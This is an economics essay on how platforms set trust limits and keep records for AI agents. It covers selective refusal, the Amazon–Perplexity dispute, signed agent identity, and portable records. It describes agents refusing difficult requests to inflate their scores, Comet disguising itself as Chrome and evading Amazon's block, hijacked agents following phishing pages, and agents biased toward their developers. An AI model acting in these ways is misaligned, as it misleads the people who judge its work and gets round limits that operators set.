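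In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite used records from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, to compare heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere. The report cards led to a better match between patients and hospitals, but surgeons and hospitals also became more selective and operated on healthier patients. Overall, treatment became more expensive and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

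The adjustment didn't prevent this because doctors can see things the official formula leaves out. If two patients look equally ill in the records but a surgeon can tell that one is frailer, the surgeon can protect a good score by turning the frailer patient away.

An agent's supplier can do the same. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests, of which 900 are easy and 100 are difficult. A good agent gets 0.1% of the easy ones and 5% of the difficult ones wrong, so it makes about six mistakes. If its supplier makes it refuse the difficult requests, its error rate falls from 0.59% to 0.1%. But the shop then passes those requests to overworked staff, who get 10% of them wrong, so the shop makes about 11 mistakes instead of six.

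*Intelligent AI Delegation* warned that agents could inflate their reputations by taking only simple tasks, and the surgery results suggest that this danger exists even among skilled professionals with a duty to their patients. Opening a log lets the shop see which requests the agent turned down, but it doesn't remove the incentive to turn them down. A supplier has an especially strong reason to refuse doubtful requests when its agent is one mistake away from losing a permission.

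Refusing a task can also be the right decision. An agent that passes a suspicious $5,000 refund to a human may be doing what the shop wants, and a rule that punished every refusal would push agents to attempt work they can't do. The shop could instead give each agent a random sample of difficult requests under human supervision and compare the agents only on those. It could also judge each agent by the mistakes made on all the requests it received, including those it passed to someone else. The selective agent in the example would then look worse than the one that tried the difficult cases.

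## Platforms that set the limits and hold the records

A supplier can pay for every log and audit a platform asks for and still have its agent stuck at the trust ceiling. The platform may sell a competing agent, or it may own the only good record of how the supplier's agent has behaved. Cheaper audits and free templates won't solve either problem, because neither comes from the cost of being open.

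### A shopping agent that Amazon wanted to keep out

Comet, a web browser from the AI start-up Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can carry out tasks for the user, such as finding and buying a product on Amazon. Transport Topics' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability* reports Amazon's account that Perplexity complied with an earlier demand, but that by August 2025 Comet was logging in to customers' accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon says it blocked Comet, and Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text in which software names itself to a website. The string would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

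Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart. Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) describes two of Amazon's own AI shopping tools: Rufus, which recommends products and manages shopping carts, and Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands inside Amazon's app.

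In a public statement, Amazon said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". Under a trust ceiling, agents need only operate openly, and those that do get more permissions. Amazon's second condition lets a platform refuse an agent however openly it operates, which gives developers a reason to disguise their agents.

In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

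The appeal depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of AI browsers to criminal charges.

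The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). But it limited its decision to hacking law and the facts of this case, as McCarthy points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). In comments published with that article, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

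Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, and the case is now back in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

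Contract law can be an effective substitute for hacking law. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the anti-hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. A platform can therefore probably still enforce a trust ceiling in the United States if it writes the ceiling into its terms. Those terms bind its customers too. Goldman warns that if websites put up more such barriers, people who don't check their permission to visit each one could accidentally expose themselves to serious legal risk.

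Muse may also be easier to challenge under hacking law than Comet. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers may contact Amazon's directly. Ropes & Gray think such a design could lead to a different ruling. A developer that wants to avoid this risk can move its agent onto the user's computer, but the shop wouldn't be able to observe the agent any more easily.

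### Security and self-interest

Amazon has real security reasons to want agents to identify themselves. Its original complaint cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant to steal data. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes another report, in which Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious site and asked its user for banking details. An agent logged in to a customer's account can spend the customer's money, and a flaw in the agent could expose everyone who uses it. If the agent looks like Chrome, Amazon can't suspend it when somebody finds a flaw, and may struggle to tell it from a thief with a stolen password.

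In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). This argument has some merit, because Amazon sees activity across millions of accounts, while each customer sees only one.

These arguments justify requiring agents to identify themselves, and probably a limit on risky actions such as changing a delivery address. They are a weaker case for permanently excluding an agent that does identify itself, although Amazon could reasonably wait to admit it until somebody has tested how easily a hostile web page could mislead it. Some of Amazon's complaints are unrelated to security, such as its objection that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. TechSpot notes that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about 10% of its revenue.

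A platform that sells advertising can profit from keeping out an agent it would otherwise admit. Suppose a marketplace earns $10 in commission on each order, plus $6 from adverts when the shopper is human. An agent's orders bring in no advertising money and cost $1 each in extra fraud. The marketplace makes $9 from an agent's order that would not otherwise have happened, but it earns $7 less when the agent places an order that a human would have placed anyway.

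| | Marketplace without adverts | Marketplace with adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an order that is new | $9 | $9 |
| Loss from an order that replaces a human's | $1 | $7 |
| Share of new orders needed to break even | 10% | 44% |

If 25% of the agent's orders are new, both marketplaces face the same security risk, but only the one with adverts profits from a ban. That marketplace can also truthfully say that the agent increases fraud. A regulator could test whether fraud is the reason for the ban by asking whether the marketplace's own agents meet the same requirements, and what evidence would be enough to admit a competitor's agent. If no evidence would be enough, the marketplace is simply excluding a competitor.

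The marketplace also leaves its customers' losses out of its calculation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents may search with less time and effort than people and know more about the products for sale, which can make sellers compete harder. A ban could therefore keep prices higher for people who would shop with agents, and perhaps for others too.

But agents' developers have conflicts of interest too. Hadfield and Koh warn that an agent could be biased towards certain marketplaces or fall under a third party's influence. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents might subtly favour their own developers, much as large platforms favour their own products. If a shopping agent skipped a cheaper offer because its developer earned a commission elsewhere, the customer would need a log of the offers the agent had considered to discover this. Moving the decision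 from platforms to developers would therefore only replace the platforms' conflict of interest with the developers'.

### Who counts as a recognized agent

A user-agent string is weak proof of identity because any program can copy one. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed IETF standard, an operator publishes a public key on its website, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. A shop that receives the request can check the signature to learn which operator sent it, but not what the agent will do or how well it works. Creating a key costs almost nothing, even for a new supplier.

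Each website can decide which signatures to accept, but many leave this to the infrastructure company that filters their traffic. One of the largest is Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and keeps a list of bots it has verified. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity from that list, accusing the company of disguising the software it used to collect web pages. Perplexity disputed the accusation, but Cloudflare's decision alone could change how a large part of the web treated Perplexity's software.

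Working with Cloudflare, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The protocol uses the same kind of signature. Visa vets the agents, and shops look up approved agents' keys in a directory. Each signature works only at one shop and for a short time, so a thief who copied one could do little with it. The agent can also pass on information that helps the shop recognize the customer and take payment.

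This service is useful to a small shop, which could hardly vet hundreds of agents itself. Visa also has a strong interest in preventing fraud on its network. But it earns money when people pay by card, so it could be slower to approve an agent that steers customers towards cheaper ways to pay. A shop that relied entirely on Visa's directory would then turn that agent away without having decided to.

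Both schemes cover only the identity layer of observability, so a recognized agent can be just as opaque as an unrecognized one. They are a good basis for setting a low trust ceiling on anonymous agents, as AGTP-TRUST does. A platform that treated recognition as proof of good conduct would give the firms that run the lists far more influence than their evidence supports.

### The lender that knows its borrower

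A platform can also hold a supplier back without banning its agent, if nobody else knows how good the agent is. Lenders have the same power over borrowers. Raghuram Rajan's *Insiders and Outsiders* (1992) compares a bank that knows a company well with lenders that don't. The bank can stop the company from wasting money on bad projects, but its knowledge also gives it bargaining power. When the company tries to leave, other lenders can't tell whether it is a good risk or one the bank was glad to lose.

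Suppose a company is safe enough for a 5% interest rate, but other lenders judge it by the average company and would charge 12%. Its own bank can charge just under 12%, collecting nearly $7,000 a year more than the risk justifies on a $100,000 loan. Rajan showed that this also harms the company's performance, because its owners have less reason to work hard when the bank will take much of the reward.

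Companies in Bolivia seem to have faced this problem. In *Time for a Change* (2010), Vasso Ioannidou and Steven Ongena found that companies that switched banks paid interest rates about 0.9 percentage points lower than those on comparable new loans from their existing banks. The new bank eventually ended the discount and raised its rates sharply, as one would expect once it knew more about the company than its competitors did.

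A lender can sometimes gain by giving up part of this power. Jorge Padilla and Marco Pagano showed in 1997 that if banks commit to sharing what they know about their borrowers, the borrowers expect lower rates in future and work harder now. Each bank earns more from its customers at the start because they perform better, but less from them later.

The same could be true of a platform. Suppose an improvement would cost a supplier $10,000 and make its agent worth $18,000 more. If only the platform can see the agent's record, it can raise its fees and take most of the $18,000, so the supplier doesn't make the improvement. If the platform has promised to share the record, other platforms can bid for the agent, and the supplier might keep $12,000. The supplier then makes the improvement and gains $2,000, while the platform gets $6,000 instead of nothing.

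The platform has to make this promise before the supplier invests and keep it afterwards. It must also expect to retain some advantage, because if competition gave the supplier the entire $18,000, the platform would gain nothing from the improvement and could lose its profit on other agents. Voluntary sharing is therefore least likely where a platform's profits depend most on suppliers being unable to leave.

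In 2000 Padilla and Pagano found that borrowers may try harder to repay if lenders share only records of defaults than if they share everything, because a borrower already known to be sound has less to fear from one default. Platforms that exchanged only reports of serious failures would deter carelessness in the same way, but a good supplier could show a new platform only that it had no bad reports, which would hardly distinguish its agent from one that had never done any work.

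### When customers can take their data with them

Open banking gives customers the right to have their bank share their transaction data with another company. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Tania Babina, Saleem Bahaj and colleagues counted 49 countries that had adopted such policies. Venture capital investment in financial technology firms, or fintechs, rose by about 50% after countries adopted the policies. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because countries whose consumers trusted fintechs more were more likely to adopt open banking.

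A British rule required large banks to share credit information on businesses with annual sales below £25 million, if the business agreed. Babina and colleagues found that this helped small businesses start borrowing from fintechs. In this case, records that customers could move helped new firms enter the market.

In Babina and colleagues' model, all customers benefit when companies use the data to give financial advice. When companies use the data for lending, competition still increases, but prices can rise for people who are expensive to serve or who want to keep their data private.

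*Open Banking* (2023), by Zhiguo He, Jing Huang and Jidong Zhou, presents a more pessimistic model, in which open banking can leave every borrower worse off even though each is free to refuse to share their data. Lenders treat a refusal as a bad sign, so people who only want privacy pay more than they did when nobody could share. People who share can also lose if the data make a fintech much better than the bank at judging risk. The bank then fears that it will win only the customers the fintech has rejected, so it competes less aggressively, and the fintech can raise its prices.

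Sharing therefore helps most when it lets a weaker competitor catch up with a stronger one. If every platform had to give its agent records to every other, the platform with the best analysts might gain the most and become harder to compete with. The EU's Data Act tries to avoid a similar outcome for connected products such as cars and household appliances. Users can have their data sent to other companies, but they can't use this right to send it to the largest platforms.

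A right to move data is also worth less if the holder can charge for the transfer. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told companies that fetch account data for other apps that they would have to pay. A fee that a large agent supplier could easily afford could prevent a small supplier from moving its record.

### Who holds an agent's record

Several parties usually hold the evidence on an agent. In Comet's case, Perplexity receives the screenshots and sends back the instructions, while Amazon knows whether the customer returned the product or reported a fraud. Chan and colleagues add that a deployer may choose not to store what users tell its agent, to protect their privacy.

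| Party | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's deployer | Instructions, tool calls, answers | Complaints and returns that reach only the shop |
| Shop or marketplace | Orders, refunds, fraud on its own site | The user's instructions and the agent's work elsewhere |
| Payment network | Payments and disputed charges at many shops | Mistakes that lead to no disputed payment |

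A supplier that discloses its refund agent's entire log can therefore still be unable to prove that the agent is good. The log lists every refund the agent made, but identifying the wrong ones requires the shop's accounts. To carry its record to another shop, the supplier needs a signed statement from the first shop, with details such as the number of refunds, the number of mistakes and how the shop checked them. A supplier would be wise to require this statement in its contract before the agent starts work.

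Combining records could let shops justify actions that none of them could justify on its own evidence. Suppose an agent has handled 5,000 refunds without a mistake at each of three shops. Using the zero-failure bound, each shop can rule out failure rates above 0.06%. With all 15,000 refunds, a shop can rule out rates above 0.02%, which is enough to justify an action that brings in $2 and could cost $10,000.

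The three records must cover the same version of the agent and similar work, and the shops must count mistakes in the same way. The total is misleading if the supplier shows only its best records, so the new shop needs a complete list of the places where the agent has worked. Even then, portability doesn't always favour entrants. An incumbent with 1.5 million clean tasks elsewhere could move into a market and overtake a small supplier that had spent a year building a lead of 15,000 tasks.

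Once a record can move, its owner may also be able to sell it. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Steven Tadelis modelled businesses that sell their names to new owners without customers noticing. In that model, good owners are never the only buyers of good names. A careless developer could buy a small company for its agent's record and then replace the agent. The record should therefore identify the owner and the agent's version, and a platform should start checking again when either changes.

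Hadfield and Koh leave open which legal institutions would give AI agents reasons to behave well. They also warn against assuming that an agent pursues the goal its builder intended. A portable record avoids this assumption because it describes what happened rather than what the agent was trying to do.

The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give business users access to the data their activity generates, and forbids the platforms to use non-public data of this kind to compete with those businesses. Complaints from sellers prompted the rules, and it isn't clear that the developer of a customer's shopping agent counts as a business user. A similar rule for agents would address a supplier's fear that the platform will use its log to build a competing product.

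### What a few scoring firms would control

Platforms may prefer to buy scores instead of exchanging records, and the credit bureaus that AGTP-TRUST suggests as scorers already know how to collect data from competing firms. A scoring firm that sells no agents has no reason to disadvantage any particular supplier. It could also combine evidence that platforms won't share with each other, although it would need much better protection against fake ratings than the blockchain registries had.

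A scoring firm would decide which evidence counted, how much to trust a new agent at first, and how suppliers could get mistakes corrected. US law gives consumers a right to dispute errors in their credit reports, but a company couldn't use it to challenge a wrong score for its agent because the law protects individuals.

When platforms share a score, an error in it also affects all of them. Suppose ten platforms judge agents separately, each with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse it is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one score with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten. Using two scoring firms with independent errors would reduce it to one in a hundred, but firms that bought the same data would tend to make the same mistakes.

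A dominant scoring firm can also raise its price. FICO, whose scores most US mortgage lenders have long had to use, raised its price per mortgage score from $3.50 in 2024 to $4.95 in 2025. That fee is small compared with the price of a house, but the same fee for each check on an agent would exceed the $2 that the agent saves on a refund. A platform could check each agent once a month, though it might miss an update between checks.

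Chan and colleagues worry that one company's agents could give it power in fields that separate agencies regulate, such as finance and law. A scoring firm could acquire similar power without running any agents, if platforms in different fields used its score to decide whether an agent could move money, draft a contract or issue a refund. Platforms can limit this power by still giving some access to agents with a poor score or none. For example, a shop that lets a poorly scored agent issue 50 supervised refunds of up to $10 can find out for itself whether the score was wrong.
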